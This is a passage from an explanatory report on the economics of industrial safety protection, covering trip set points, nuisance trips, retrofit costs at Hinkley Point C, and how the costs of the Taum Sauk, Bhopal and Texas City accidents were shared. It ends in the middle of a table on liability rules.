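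Running closer to a limit causes more trips unless the controller reduces every kind of disturbance in proportion to the lost margin. If the controller halves ordinary fluctuations, a margin cut from 1 bar to 0.5 bar is still five standard deviations wide, but it gives half as much protection against a jump that the controller can't prevent.

### More demands on the trip

Most excursions above 18 bar would end by themselves. Some would not, and those are demands on the trip. The frequency with which the trip fails when needed is:

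failures a year = demands a year × probability of failure on demand

Suppose one excursion in 100 would keep rising, and the trip misses one demand in 100. Ordinary fluctuations would then cause a pressure rise that the trip fails to stop about once in 31,000 years at a set point of 17.5 bar, and about once in 340 years at 17.6 bar. The relief valve would still have to fail before the reactor was at risk, but the plant would rely on it 90 times as often at the higher set point. The true increase would be somewhat smaller, because frequent trips also act as tests that would reveal a broken trip sooner.

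A smaller margin also gives operators less time to respond. If a slow failure raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, they have ten minutes from 17 bar and five from 17.5 bar. They may then fail more often than the one time in ten that HSE assumes is typical, which would add still more demands.

Plants should therefore compare their actual demand rate with the one their designers assumed. Miller (2025), in *Ethylene Plant Case Studies*, did this for the protective functions on a refrigeration compressor. The designers expected one demand in four years. The safety system's log recorded 17, while the staff's records listed two. Miller does not give the period and judges both counts too high. The difference between the counts is good evidence that the plant didn't know its demand rate. It also suggests that many of the log entries were not real demands, so the count of 17 is weak evidence of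 danger.

Nuisance trips can weaken protection too. Ye warns that operators lose trust in a protective function after frequent false trips and may then bypass it temporarily or permanently. Nuisance trips also preceded changes to the overflow protection at the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, which failed in 2005.

### Restarts are dangerous

After a trip, operators have to restart the plant, using procedures they may rarely practise. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, cites an estimate that incidents are five times more common during start-up than during normal operation. It also cites a 2010 study that found half of refinery incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

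CSB took the fivefold figure from a 1995 guidebook, which cited a 1992 collection of large property losses. The figure can be checked against *Startup Hazards* (2005), a bulletin from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). Of the 38 major incidents that CSB had investigated since 1998, three happened during the start-up of continuous equipment. That is only 8 per cent, but continuous plants spend little of their time starting up, and the three incidents killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The count leaves out start-ups of batch processes.

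If the fivefold figure means incidents per hour, a one-day restart carries as much risk as five days of normal running. It replaces one normal day, so each trip adds four days' worth of risk. One trip every three years would then raise the invented plant's annual risk by less than half a per cent, and 29 trips a year would raise it by about a third.

Restarts after a trip may differ from the ones in the accident reports. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes four accidents, none of which clearly followed a nuisance trip. Two happened around start-up after planned maintenance, and another happened when operators brought a spare heat exchanger into service. A quick restart of a plant that is still warm and full may be safer, because nobody has opened the pipes or changed the equipment.

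The fourth accident, at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, shows how stopping a plant can create a new hazard. After a shutdown, a solid formed and blocked a pipe. Workers spent several days finding the blockage and then used hot water to clear it. Methyl mercaptan from behind the blockage escaped into a building through a vent line and killed four employees.

A new control system can make a restart more dangerous. In 2008, a pesticide unit at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia exploded and killed two people during a restart after a long outage to upgrade its controls. The Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that the operators had too little training on the new system. A company that installs a learned controller during a shutdown faces a similar risk, because its operators have to learn the new system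 during the restart, when the plant is most hazardous.

### Flaring and the neighbours

A petrochemical plant that stops suddenly often has to burn its excess gas in a flare, which prevents a dangerous build-up but makes noise, light and smoke. At ExxonMobil's Mossmorran plant in Scotland, a faulty cable shut down one boiler on 21 April 2019. Other boilers and furnaces were already down for maintenance, so the plant ran short of steam and had to stop completely. Scotland's prosecution service, COPFS, reports in *Chemical company fined for pollution breach after plant shutdown* that a restart takes about five days and that the plant had to flare continuously until it was complete.

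The environmental regulator, SEPA, received more than 900 complaints, its highest number for a single event. Residents compared the noise to a jet engine, and some feared an explosion. According to SEPA's *ExxonMobil Chemical Limited fined £176,000 for six days of flaring* (2025), the flare produced dark smoke for 110 minutes, although the permit allowed only 15. The fine was much smaller than the cost of the £140 million upgrade, including quieter flares, that followed SEPA's demands for improvements at the site.

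It isn't clear whether a protective device shut the boiler down, but a nuisance trip would have had the same effect. The case also shows a weakness in judging each instrument only once, as in the Kenexis rule, because the failure of one boiler matters far more when others are out of service. Compressor trips can have the same result. The Courier's *Environment watchdog disappointed at Mossmorran flaring days after restart* reports that one led to more flaring soon after the plant reopened from a six-month shutdown.

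Texas has the best data on the wider harm. The Environmental Integrity Project (2023), a campaign group, used companies' reports to the state to count 21,769 unauthorised releases from industrial sites over six years. Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis (2021), in *The health consequences of excess emissions*, compared such releases with ozone measurements and nearby deaths. They estimate that the releases killed an average of 35 elderly Texans a year between 2002 and 2017, and caused total damage of at least $74 million a year.

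Those figures cover hurricanes, explosions and poor maintenance as well as trips, so trips cause only an unknown part of the harm. Dividing the annual damage by the annual number of releases gives a crude average of about $20,000 per release. It is crude because the two studies cover different periods and a few large releases probably cause most of the harm. The amount is small compared with a trip that costs $500,000, but the neighbours bear it, so the owner does not include it when calculating the best set point.

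### Steadier control can prevent trips

A plant doesn't have to use all of its extra steadiness to raise the set point. The old set point of 17 bar was also five standard deviations below the trip, so at ten upward crossings an hour the invented plant tripped once in three years. If the new controller halves the deviation and the set point rises only to 17.4 bar, ordinary fluctuations cause one trip in 750 years. The plant earns an extra $400,000 a year from the higher pressure and saves about $163,000 a year by avoiding trips. The total of about $563,000 is more than the $500,000 it would gain at 17.5 bar, where it would trip as often as before.

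Engineers can also design a controller to avoid trips. In *Existence of Minimum Upcrossing Controllers*, Hansson and Hagander minimise the probability that a signal rises through a given level. They find the best controller by searching a family of standard designs that balance several kinds of fluctuation differently. An optimal controller exists only if some design can make the signal's variance small enough. A learned controller could also be trained to avoid trips if its training included a realistic penalty for each one.

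There is little evidence from working plants. Honeywell's *Stop the Domino Effect* describes a liquefied natural gas plant where one compressor's trip used to set off others. Compressor Controls Corporation changed the control system so that the compressors could run more independently, and Honeywell presents this as ending the cascading trips. The change used conventional control rather than AI, and the account comes from a vendor.

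Short trials can't show whether learned controllers cause more trips. ENEOS's controller ran its distillation tower for 35 days without a manual takeover, and Zhan and colleagues' controller kept within its temperature limits for more than 2,000 hours. Both results are encouraging, but a plant that trips on average once every three years has a 97 per cent chance of running any 35 days without a trip. A new controller would have to run for about nine years without a trip to show with 95 per cent confidence that it trips less often than that.

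Plants can learn faster by counting smaller excursions. At 17.5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, the formula predicts that the pressure will rise through 17.8 bar about 19 times a week. If the real count is 60, large swings are more common than a bell curve predicts, and the operators should lower the set point before the plant trips. A count near 19 is less informative, because the week may not include the few bad hours that cause most of the year's trips.

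## What does it cost to add hardwired protection to a working plant?

The protective device is often the cheapest part of a retrofit. The owner may also have to stop the plant to fit it, run new cables or pipes, and build somewhere for released material to go. Installing the same device costs much less in a new plant, where engineers can leave room for it before construction starts.

### The parts of the bill

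Suppose the owner of the invented plant is considering two retrofits. One adds a relay trip beside the existing programmable trip. The other fits a larger relief valve, which needs a wider discharge pipe and a bigger flare. The figures are again invented.

| Part of the retrofit | Relay trip | Larger relief valve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard study and design | $40,000 | $150,000 |
| Device | $20,000 | $60,000 |
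| Wiring or piping | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Path for released material | None | $3,000,000 |
| Testing and records | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total if fitted during planned maintenance** | **$150,000** | **$3,850,000** |
| Stopping the plant specially | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total with a special stop** | **$650,000** | **$4,350,000** |

The hazard study shows what could go wrong and how quickly. Lampe and Gold advise engineers to compare the variable that could become dangerous, the valve or pump that drives it, and the strength of whatever contains the process. The work grows quickly with the number of control loops, because the loops affect one another. Lampe and Gold therefore suggest starting with the loops that matter most to the plant's purpose.

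Wiring and piping costs depend on how much existing equipment the new device can use. A new sensor may need a new opening in the vessel, and a new shutdown valve means cutting into a pipe. Marszal's analogue copy of a trip avoids both by using an existing fitting and valve, but the old and new trips both fail if that valve sticks.

A learned controller that halves the pressure fluctuations earns the invented plant $500,000 a year. That would repay the relay trip in under four months, or in 16 months if the plant had to shut down specially for the installation. The larger relief valve would take about eight years. If the plant already has advanced process control, the learned controller adds only $250,000 a year, and each payback period doubles.

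### Stopping the plant

Ansari and colleagues allow $8,000 for two-of-three voting on a level sensor. This covers procurement, administration and installation, but not lost production. Their example facility produces oil worth $300,000 a day. If the owner loses 25 to 75 per cent of the value of delayed oil, as they assume, a one-day stop to install the sensors would cost $75,000 to $225,000, or 9 to 28 times the $8,000.

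Even a three-hour stop would cost more than the $8,000. Ansari and colleagues allow 15 minutes for the shutdown, half an hour for the decision to restart and two and a half hours for the restart. Staff spend much of that time resetting shutdown valves, which they have to do on site at about ten minutes per valve. At a US refinery, the lowest cost estimate for a five-day restart is 11 times the price of the invented plant's relay trip.

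Owners therefore prefer to do this work during planned maintenance, which may be years away. A learned controller is software, so engineers can usually install and tune it while the plant runs. If a company wants a relay trip in place before it gives the controller direct control, it has to delay the controller or pay for an extra shutdown.

### A bigger flare or a set of trips

Flammable gas from a relief valve usually goes to a flare. Toxic gas may go to a scrubber, where a liquid absorbs it. Several units often share one flare, so engineers size it for an event that makes many of them release gas at once, such as a power failure that stops cooling pumps across the site.

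Suppose five units like the invented plant share a flare that can burn 300 tonnes an hour. If all five lost cooling at once, each would release 80 tonnes an hour, for a total of 400. The owner could enlarge the flare for $3 million, or fit each unit with a relay trip that cuts off feed and heat before the relief valve opens. At $150,000 each, the trips would cost $750,000. Every unit would keep its relief valve, but fewer valves would open at the same time.

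The flare can handle three units at once, so at least four of the five trips would have to fail to overload it. If each trip fails on one demand in 100 and the failures are independent, the chance of an overload is about 1 in 20 million for each power failure. If 5 per cent of trip failures have a common cause that disables all five trips, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000. With one such power failure every five years, the flare would be overloaded about once in 10,000 years.

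Programmable trips could match those figures for accidental failures. But an intruder who disabled all five trips and then stopped the cooling pumps could overload the flare at will. An owner who relies on trips instead of building a bigger flare therefore has a particular reason to hardwire them.

Nuisance trips could eventually use up the $2.25 million saving. If each trip function relies on one sensor that reads too high once in ten years, the site has a nuisance trip every two years on average. At $500,000 each, these trips cost $250,000 a year and cancel the saving after nine years. Two-of-three voting would prevent most of them, so the comparison should include the cost of the extra sensors from the start.

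The size of one valve can also determine whether a fault sends gas to the flare or stops the plant. In the facility that Ansari and colleagues describe, a false level reading can block the flow of gas from a separator (a vessel that separates oil, gas and water) to the compressors. If the separator's pressure control valve could pass the full flow, the gas would go to the flare and the plant would lose only that gas. The valve in their example is too small for that, so the pressure rises until a trip closes the separator's inlet. Liquid then backs up in the vessel upstream, and another trip stops production.

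Real flare projects can be very expensive, although the £140 million that ExxonMobil spent at Mossmorran also paid for other improvements.

### Why early changes are cheaper

The designers of Ansari and colleagues' facility also built in some protection from the start. Oil flows from one separator into a second that normally runs at much lower pressure. The second vessel's design pressure is 20 bar, equal to the highest operating pressure of the first, so high-pressure gas that breaks through should not burst it. The vessel's strength provides protection that would otherwise require a trip. A new plant can get this protection by ordering a thicker vessel, but an existing plant would have to replace the vessel and perhaps its pipes and foundations.

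Late changes can also make earlier tests useless. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station the French company EDF is building in south-west England, the original design used fibrous insulation around the main reactor components. After a pipe break, loose fibres could clog the filters that protect the emergency cooling. The owner eventually chose metal insulation for most of the plant. According to the owner's account in a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024), the metal took up more space, so engineers had to change the layout and redesign the filters. They also had to test pumps again, because test data from the French version of the reactor no longer applied.

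ONR has no figures for the cost of the new insulation. It reports that the owner formally requested the change about seven years after the design assessment ended, and gave no reason for the delay.

### The backup system at Hinkley Point C

The best-documented hardwired addition is also at Hinkley Point C. The regulator raised the problem while assessing the design between 2008 and 2012, before construction, so the addition wasn't a retrofit to a working plant. But the reactor's designers, EDF and AREVA, already had a detailed design that the new equipment had to fit into.

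The original control and safety systems all ran on software. ONR objected that they were too closely connected and too similar. Both of the technologies they used came from the same company, so one hidden bug might disable a safety system and its backup together. ONR asked for independent systems that would not share a fault and suggested a hardwired backup as one option, which EDF and AREVA then proposed.

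Besides the backup, ONR's close-out report on the issue credits the designers with claiming less reliability for the computer systems and making some network communication one-way. Those changes probably took up much less space than a new set of cabinets.

John Fingleton led a taskforce that the British government set up to make nuclear regulation faster and cheaper. His *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that the extra system required 76 more equipment cabinets for each of the two reactors and control panels twice as large in the main control room. The cabinets and stricter cooling requirements called for more air conditioning, which required two additional floors in the buildings that house the safety equipment. Designing the backup took more than a decade.

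Reliable cooling required still more hardwired equipment. The electronics could overheat without air conditioning, so the owner raised it to the highest safety class. The air conditioning then needed a control system of the same class based on a different technology, so the owner made that system non-computerised too.

Fingleton's review puts the added cost at "hundreds of millions", presumably of pounds, but gives no breakdown or source. CND Salisbury's *Hinkley* (2026), a campaign group's digest of news reports, gives the latest estimate for the whole project as £35 billion in 2015 prices. If both figures are in the same prices, a backup costing £200 million to £900 million would be 0.6 to 2.6 per cent of the total.

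The backup therefore can't explain most of the project's overrun or much of the extra concrete. EDF said that British rules led to 7,000 design changes and 25 per cent more concrete. ONR estimates that the control and cooling changes to the safety buildings added less than 2 per cent to the concrete in the main construction contract. The expensive part was probably redesigning the buildings and everything inside them, which ONR accepts took considerable effort.

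Fingleton and ONR disagree about whether the money was well spent. His review cites the backup as an example of the high cost of adapting a foreign design to national requirements. ONR considers the change proportionate and points out that the designers never used their legal right to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Neither is neutral, since his taskforce's job was to find ways to cut costs and ONR was reviewing its own decisions.

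The owner didn't object to the backup, but may not have thought it was worth its price. Fingleton reports that nuclear companies often add safety measures because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. But Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility.

ONR also says that hardwired equipment resists cyber-attack, a benefit the designers did not count at the time. Without that equipment, the owner would have to spend much more on protecting the software. ONR suggests that the backup might save money over the station's life, but gives no calculation.

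### Three reactors at different stages

The French and Finnish regulators shared ONR's objection, and the three issued a joint statement. The responses differed, partly because the projects were at different stages.

| Reactor | Stage when regulators raised the problem | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | Backup already in the design by the time of the British assessment | Hardwired backup |
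| Hinkley Point C, Britain | Design under assessment, before construction | Hardwired backup |
| Flamanville 3, France | Design further advanced | Some safety functions duplicated across the two existing systems |

Flamanville shows how delay can rule out an option. Its engineers duplicated functions between two computer systems instead of adding a third system, and ONR says this achieved a similar outcome. But duplication does not by itself provide a software-free backup, so the plant may lack the protection against cyber-attack that ONR now values at Hinkley.

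The Finnish reactor at Olkiluoto also has a hardwired backup, so Britain's request may have been less unusual than Hinkley's managing director, Stuart Crooks, suggests. In a letter quoted by Utility Week, he calls the equipment the "unique British instrument and control system". Its details may be unique.

Fingleton wants British regulators to rely more on approvals by trusted regulators abroad. The government is acting on all of his recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. Relying more on foreign approvals could prevent some late changes to imported designs, but it might not have prevented this one, because the foreign regulators had found the same weakness.

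### The official American estimate

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has estimated the nationwide cost of safer technology. Its 2024 Risk Management Program rule requires some sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to look for safer technologies, assess whether they are practicable and install certain measures. The law firm Sidley warned companies in its *Environmental Update* (2024) that compliance might require significant capital spending.

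EPA now proposes to withdraw much of this. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates how much companies would save, and so breaks down the expected cost of the safer-technology requirements.

| Requirement | Expected cost per year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial evaluation | $18.5 million | 9% |
| Practicability assessment | $27.0 million | 13% |
| Installing the measures | $168.7 million | 79% |
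| **Total** | **$214.2 million** | |

(The shares don't add up to 100 because of rounding. The costs are in 2022 dollars and use a discount rate of 3 per cent.)

Installation costs almost four times as much as the two kinds of study together. The estimate doesn't separate the costs of the device, the piping and the lost production, so we can't tell which is largest. It covers safer technology in general, which can also mean using a less dangerous chemical or building a containment wall, so it isn't a price for hardwired protection alone.

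Smaller companies would bear little of the cost. EPA expects the proposal to save 2,257 small private companies an average of $87,400 each over ten years. Their combined savings of about $197 million are less than a tenth of the roughly $2.3 billion total before discounting. The amounts probably vary widely, since a company that only has to do a study pays far less than one that has to rebuild part of a plant.

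All these figures are forecasts. EPA asked companies to report what they had already spent to comply with the 2024 rule, and their answers could show whether the forecasts were realistic.

The proposal would keep the evaluation of safer technology for new processes in the program's strictest category, at an expected cost of $8.8 million a year. This makes economic sense because a new process is still cheap to change early in its design. But it would do little for existing plants, where companies are most likely to put off expensive changes.

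The 2024 rule took effect on 10 May 2024, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing office. Companies have until May 2027 to comply with many of its requirements. EPA published its proposal to revise the rule on 24 February 2026 and later extended the comment period to 11 May. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). EPA appears not to have issued one by early December 2026. Until a final version takes effect, companies have to decide whether to prepare for deadlines that the government may cancel.

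### The cheap end

Idaho National Laboratory's guidance starts with much simpler equipment, such as a float switch that disconnects a pump when a tank is full. Similarly, a timer can prevent a motor from restarting too soon, and a metal stop can keep a valve from opening too far. Each device can block one dangerous action without a computer.

Miller and Freeman give no prices for such devices. They advise companies to consider the burden of maintaining the devices as well as installing them, and to do the full cost-benefit analysis only after drawing up a detailed plan. One reason is that any design change can introduce new risks. For example, a float switch may stick and fail to stop the pump, so staff have to test it.

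If a physical device is impractical, Miller and Freeman suggest measures that help the company notice, contain or recover from an attack. These may be cheaper, but they don't make the worst outcome impossible. The guidance therefore ranks devices that do in a separate class, and leaves the final choice to the company's senior managers.

A cheap device can sometimes increase output. In the invented plant, the margin between the trip setting and the reactor's rating includes 0.8 bar to allow for the trip's response time in the worst failure. Suppose that failure is a feed valve opening fully, and the plant never needs the valve more than half open. A metal stop could then keep the valve from opening past halfway. If that halved how fast the pressure could rise, 0.4 bar would be enough. The owner could raise the trip setting and the set point by 0.4 bar, which would be worth $400,000 a year,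 if no other failure raised the pressure faster and no other limit prevented the increase.

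## Who pays when protection is loosened to keep output up?

A plant's owner collects the extra income from looser protection every year. If an accident follows, part of the cost falls on workers, neighbours, insurers and customers. When the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri collapsed in 2005, insurers paid most of the cost that can be traced. BP paid heavily for the explosion at its Texas City refinery the same year. At Bhopal in 1984, the victims bore most of the loss.

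### A reservoir with no overflow

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir when electricity is cheap and letting it run back down through turbines when electricity is expensive. AI played no part in the failure. The plant used conventional programmable controllers, and operators at another site started and stopped the pumps remotely.

The upper reservoir had no spillway to carry away excess water. Paul C. Rizzo Associates' *Forensic Investigation and Root Cause Analysis*, written for the owner, presumes that the designers left it out because only the pumps and rain could fill the reservoir. Preventing an overflow therefore depended on instruments to stop the pumps in time.

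The reservoir also had very little operating margin. A 10-foot concrete wall stood on its bank of dumped rock, and the plant routinely stored water 6 to 8 feet up that wall. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) calls this unprecedented for a dam of its type. The bank had settled unevenly, so the lowest point of the wall, at an elevation of 1596.99 feet, was only about a foot above the normal full level of 1596. Cabin Creek, a Colorado reservoir designed at about the same time, kept its water 9 feet below the top of its wall. Pumping once overfilled Cabin Creek too, but its dam survived.

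### How the backup stopped working

In 2004 the owner, Ameren's Missouri utility, lined the reservoir with plastic to stop leaks. Bolts would have pierced the liner, so the installers did not bolt down the pipe that held the new water gauges. Two backup probes near the top of the wall were supposed to stop the pumps if water touched them. After they had caused shutdowns, someone raised them.

| Level | Elevation in feet |
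| --- | --- |
| Normal full level | 1596.0 |
| Lower probe, as designed | 1596.0 |
| Upper probe, as designed | 1596.2 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1596.99 |
| Lower probe, after it was raised | 1597.4 |
| Upper probe, after it was raised | 1597.7 |

In their new positions, the probes could not prevent an overflow, because water would pour over the low part of the wall before reaching them. The original positions were also flawed, because the lower probe was at the normal full level, where small waves or a slight overfill could touch it.

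The mistake may have been hard to see from beside the probes, because both were still below the top of the wall there. The engineer who first set them had placed them 24 and 22 inches below the top, and in October 2005 he found them 7 and 4 inches below it. Those distances fit the elevations in the table if the wall beside the probes stood at about 1598 feet, a foot higher than at its lowest point.

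The plant's software had also changed, so that the pumps stopped only if both probes stayed wet for 60 seconds. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006) lists this among the alleged violations, along with a change that made the emergency alarm wait for the second probe.

The delay alone used little of the margin. Two pumps at full flow delivered 6,000 cubic feet of water a second, enough to raise a reservoir of roughly 50 acres by about 2 inches in a minute. If the probes had stayed at their design heights, the new logic would have stopped the pumps at about 1596.4 feet, some 7 inches below the low point of the wall. Moving the probes disabled the protection, and a relay circuit connected to the same probes would have failed too.

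### Why did someone raise the probes?

The investigators and the owner, AmerenUE, disagree about when the probes were moved, who moved them and why. The Missouri commission's staff and AmerenUE date the move to 1 December 2004, but the federal order refers to a change on 1 October 2005. A consultant wrote that he had been at the reservoir on the December date to pull up the probes, but neither he nor AmerenUE's employees could recall who moved them. The commission's staff concluded that a plant supervisor had helped. In its reply, AmerenUE produced records showing that he was at a training course in St. Louis that day.

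The state police report found that employees had readjusted the probes to keep the plant running at full capacity, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) reports that employees told the police the probes were too high for the water to touch.

AmerenUE denied that anyone had compromised safety for profit. It attributed the collapse to a series of errors in judging the plant's safety, combined with defects in the original construction.

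These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A probe at the normal full level will sometimes stop the pumps. The two simple ways to prevent that are to keep the water lower, which reduces output, or to move the probe higher. Someone who wanted to protect output would have moved the probe, and so would someone who only wanted to end nuisance trips.

### What the top two feet were worth

On 25 September 2005, water went over the wall, which the owner attributed to waves. Two days later, staff found that a gauge was giving false readings, and on 4 October they found that its pipe had come loose. The plant lowered its operating level from 1596 to 1594 feet and began regular visual checks of the water.

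Managers disagreed about what this had achieved. One believed that a reading of 1594 now meant a true level of 1596, and that the change therefore only corrected for the faulty gauge. The supervisor who helped make the adjustment testified that the water really was two feet lower, and three people in the company's power-trading operation thought so too.

The plant's superintendent and the coordinator on the trading floor differed on what two feet of water was worth. The superintendent wrote in an email that "everyone" wanted to know the plan, because the plant was generating less. The coordinator testified that any reduction was insignificant, that nobody had noticed it, and that the value of the two feet was fairly small.

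A rough calculation supports the coordinator. The reservoir held 4,350 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot) over a depth of about 90 feet, so the top two feet held about 100 acre-feet. With a drop of some 860 feet and turbines that are 85 per cent efficient, that water produces about 75 megawatt-hours, or ten minutes of the plant's full output. Assuming the plant earned $40 per megawatt-hour after paying for pumping, the two feet would be worth $3,000 a cycle, or about $1.1 million a year at one cycle a day.

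Lowering the water level by two feet was not enough. Water reached the top of the wall when the target level was 1594, so the gauges must have been reading about 3 feet too low. Lowering the level by another 3 feet would have cost about $320,000 over the ten weeks between the discovery of the loose pipe and the collapse, and would probably have kept the water below the top of the wall, unless the gauge error had grown.

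Repairing the loose pipe would have been even better, but the work had to fit around the power-marketing schedule. The commission's staff found that the marketing unit had rebuffed an engineer's attempts to schedule a shutdown for the repair. AmerenUE replied that part of the difficulty was finding a date for a diver, and that neither the engineer nor the trading coordinator thought the pipe put the dam at risk.

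The owner's policy let plant managers stop the plant for safety at any time without asking anyone, but required them to schedule ordinary repairs with the traders. The superintendent told the police that he had the power to stop the plant. He said his superiors had overruled him in the past, though never on safety. Nobody classed the loose pipe as a safety problem, so the repair waited.

### The collapse and the bill

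Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. The water washed out a gap 720 feet wide at the top of the bank, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain through a state park and swept away the superintendent's house. All five members of his family were injured, and the Southeast Missourian's *Regulators approve $172 million Ameren Missouri electric rate increase* describes the three children's injuries as critical.

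The staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission called the collapse entirely avoidable and blamed the company's management. Their report has less legal weight than a judgment. The commission issued an order "receiving" it in December 2007, in a proceeding where it had already ruled out action against the company.

The owner settled with the family within ten weeks. Its settlement with the state took almost two years and came to about $180 million in cash and property. Leonard (2007), reporting for the Associated Press, itemised it:

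| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cleaning up and restoring the park area | $103 million |
| Extending a cycling and hiking trail, including land rights | $33 million |
| State parks, conservation, monitoring and emergency costs | $29 million |
| Local development and schools | $12 million |
| Property taxes over four years | $2.4 million |

The owner would probably have owed some of the property tax anyway. It also gave the state the first right to buy a mountain, valued at $33 million, which the $180 million seems to leave out. The state promised not to bring criminal charges. Under the federal agreement, the owner also paid a $10 million penalty and $5 million for projects near the plant. It neither admitted nor denied the violations.

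Rebuilding the reservoir cost $489 million, of which insurance covered $400 million. In 2011 the owner asked to recover the remaining $89 million from electricity customers, which would have added about $10.4 million to the revenue it could collect under the new rates. The Missouri Public Service Commission refused to let it charge customers for any of that amount.

The owner had promised not to charge customers for the rebuilding, except for "enhancements" and costs it would have faced even without the collapse. It argued that federal inspectors would soon have required a new dam anyway. The commission answered that nobody could know this, since the old dam had passed its inspection in 2003. It added that the company had built the dam badly. Up to 18 inches of soil and vegetation lay under parts of the foundation, where the design allowed 2 inches.

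The owner also listed $67 million of new features as enhancements, including a structure to release overflowing water. The commission rejected this too, because modern safety standards require such features. In *Concurrence of Commissioner Jeff Davis*, Davis agreed with the overall decision but differed from his colleagues on the enhancements. An appeals court upheld the refusal, according to the case record on Leagle.

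Customers may still have lost money. The owner had set its rates as if the plant were running, so that customers kept the benefit of its cheap peak power. But according to another Missouri Public Service Commission document, the state's consumer advocate objected that these rates left out income from selling the plant's capacity (its availability to generate when needed). The advocate valued the capacity at $2 per kilowatt a month for 430 megawatts, or about $10 million a year. Customers may also have paid indirectly for some of the insurers' $400 million, because insurance premiums are usually part of a utility's running costs.

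The owner told the commission it had absorbed about $94 million in deductibles, fines, lost output and other expenses, on top of the $89 million. That makes $183 million, or 31 per cent of the $583 million that can be traced in the rate case. Insurers paid the other 69 per cent. Their true share was probably higher, because $94 million is too little to cover the state and federal settlements, and liability insurers presumably paid much of the difference.

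The owner also got a better reservoir. The new dam extended the plant's remaining life by at least 80 years, which offsets part of the $89 million.

### Bhopal and Texas City

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate and started a violent reaction at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The relief valve opened as designed, but the equipment for dealing with the escaping gas was not ready. The scrubber was on standby, and workers had disconnected the flare for maintenance. Months earlier, the plant had also shut down the tank's refrigeration.

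Unofficial but commonly repeated estimates put the saving on refrigeration at less than $100 a day. That order of magnitude is plausible for one cooling unit at a plant that was losing money and cutting costs.

Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800, and many thousands more people died or fell ill later. Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement with the Indian government. According to Broughton, families of the dead received an average of about $2,200. In 2023, India's Supreme Court rejected a government request for more money.

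Union Carbide has always blamed sabotage for the water in the tank, but sabotage would not explain why the protective systems were out of service. Even working systems might only have reduced the harm, because the designers had not sized the scrubber or the flare for such a large release.

At Texas City, operators overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up on 23 March 2005. Its relief valves opened and sent hot liquid to a drum whose vent stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All of the dead were contract workers in or near temporary trailers.

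A flare would have burned the vapour safely. The Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report describes several occasions on which the refinery's successive owners, Amoco and BP, could have connected the stack to one. In 1997 Amoco replaced the worn drum with another of the same design. A 2002 email, later made public through lawsuits, advised saving about $150,000 by not making the connection. The full cost, including piping, would probably have been higher.

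The board put the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion. BP paid for most of them, including compensation to the families, and later paid a $50 million criminal fine.

| | Saving | Loss | Who bore most of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taum Sauk | About $320,000 (rough estimate for a further 3 feet of water over ten weeks) | More than $583 million, and five injured | Insurers, then the owner |
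| Bhopal | Less than $100 a day on refrigeration (unofficial) | Thousands of deaths and lasting illness | The victims |
| Texas City | About $150,000 (from an email) | 15 deaths, 180 injured and more than $1.5 billion | BP financially, contract workers physically |

The savings look very small beside the losses, partly because these plants were chosen because they had accidents. Other plants have made similar savings without an accident, and nobody has investigated them. The table therefore can't show whether a saving was worth the risk when it was made, since that depends on how likely an accident was.

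In both Bhopal and Texas City, the mechanical relief valves worked. The companies had saved money on the equipment downstream of the valves, so a check of the valves alone would have missed the problem.

### When a company can't pay for the harm

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, which should discourage it from taking bad risks. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* why this deterrent fails if the harm exceeds the company's assets. A company is "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court would award. Because it can't lose more than it owns, it treats a huge accident as if it were a smaller one.

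In Shavell's model, a company spends an amount *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the resulting chance of an accident. Society does best when the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × harm

The company instead minimises what it expects to pay:

x + p(x) × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

If a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, each dollar it spends on care saves the company less than it saves society, so it spends too little. Shavell adds that such companies will also take up dangerous activities too often and have less reason to buy liability insurance, since much of a policy's value would go to victims the company could not have paid anyway.

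Suppose the invented plant could raise its trip setting by 0.3 bar and earn an extra $300,000 a year. The higher setting would raise the yearly chance of a rupture from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and a rupture would do $500 million of harm to the neighbours. The expected harm rises by $500,000 a year, which is more than the extra earnings, so the change is bad for society. Whether the company makes it depends on its assets and on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the company pays for any rupture, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. A court would treat the higher setting here as careless.

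| Company's assets | Extra expected payment, strict liability | Extra expected payment, negligence |
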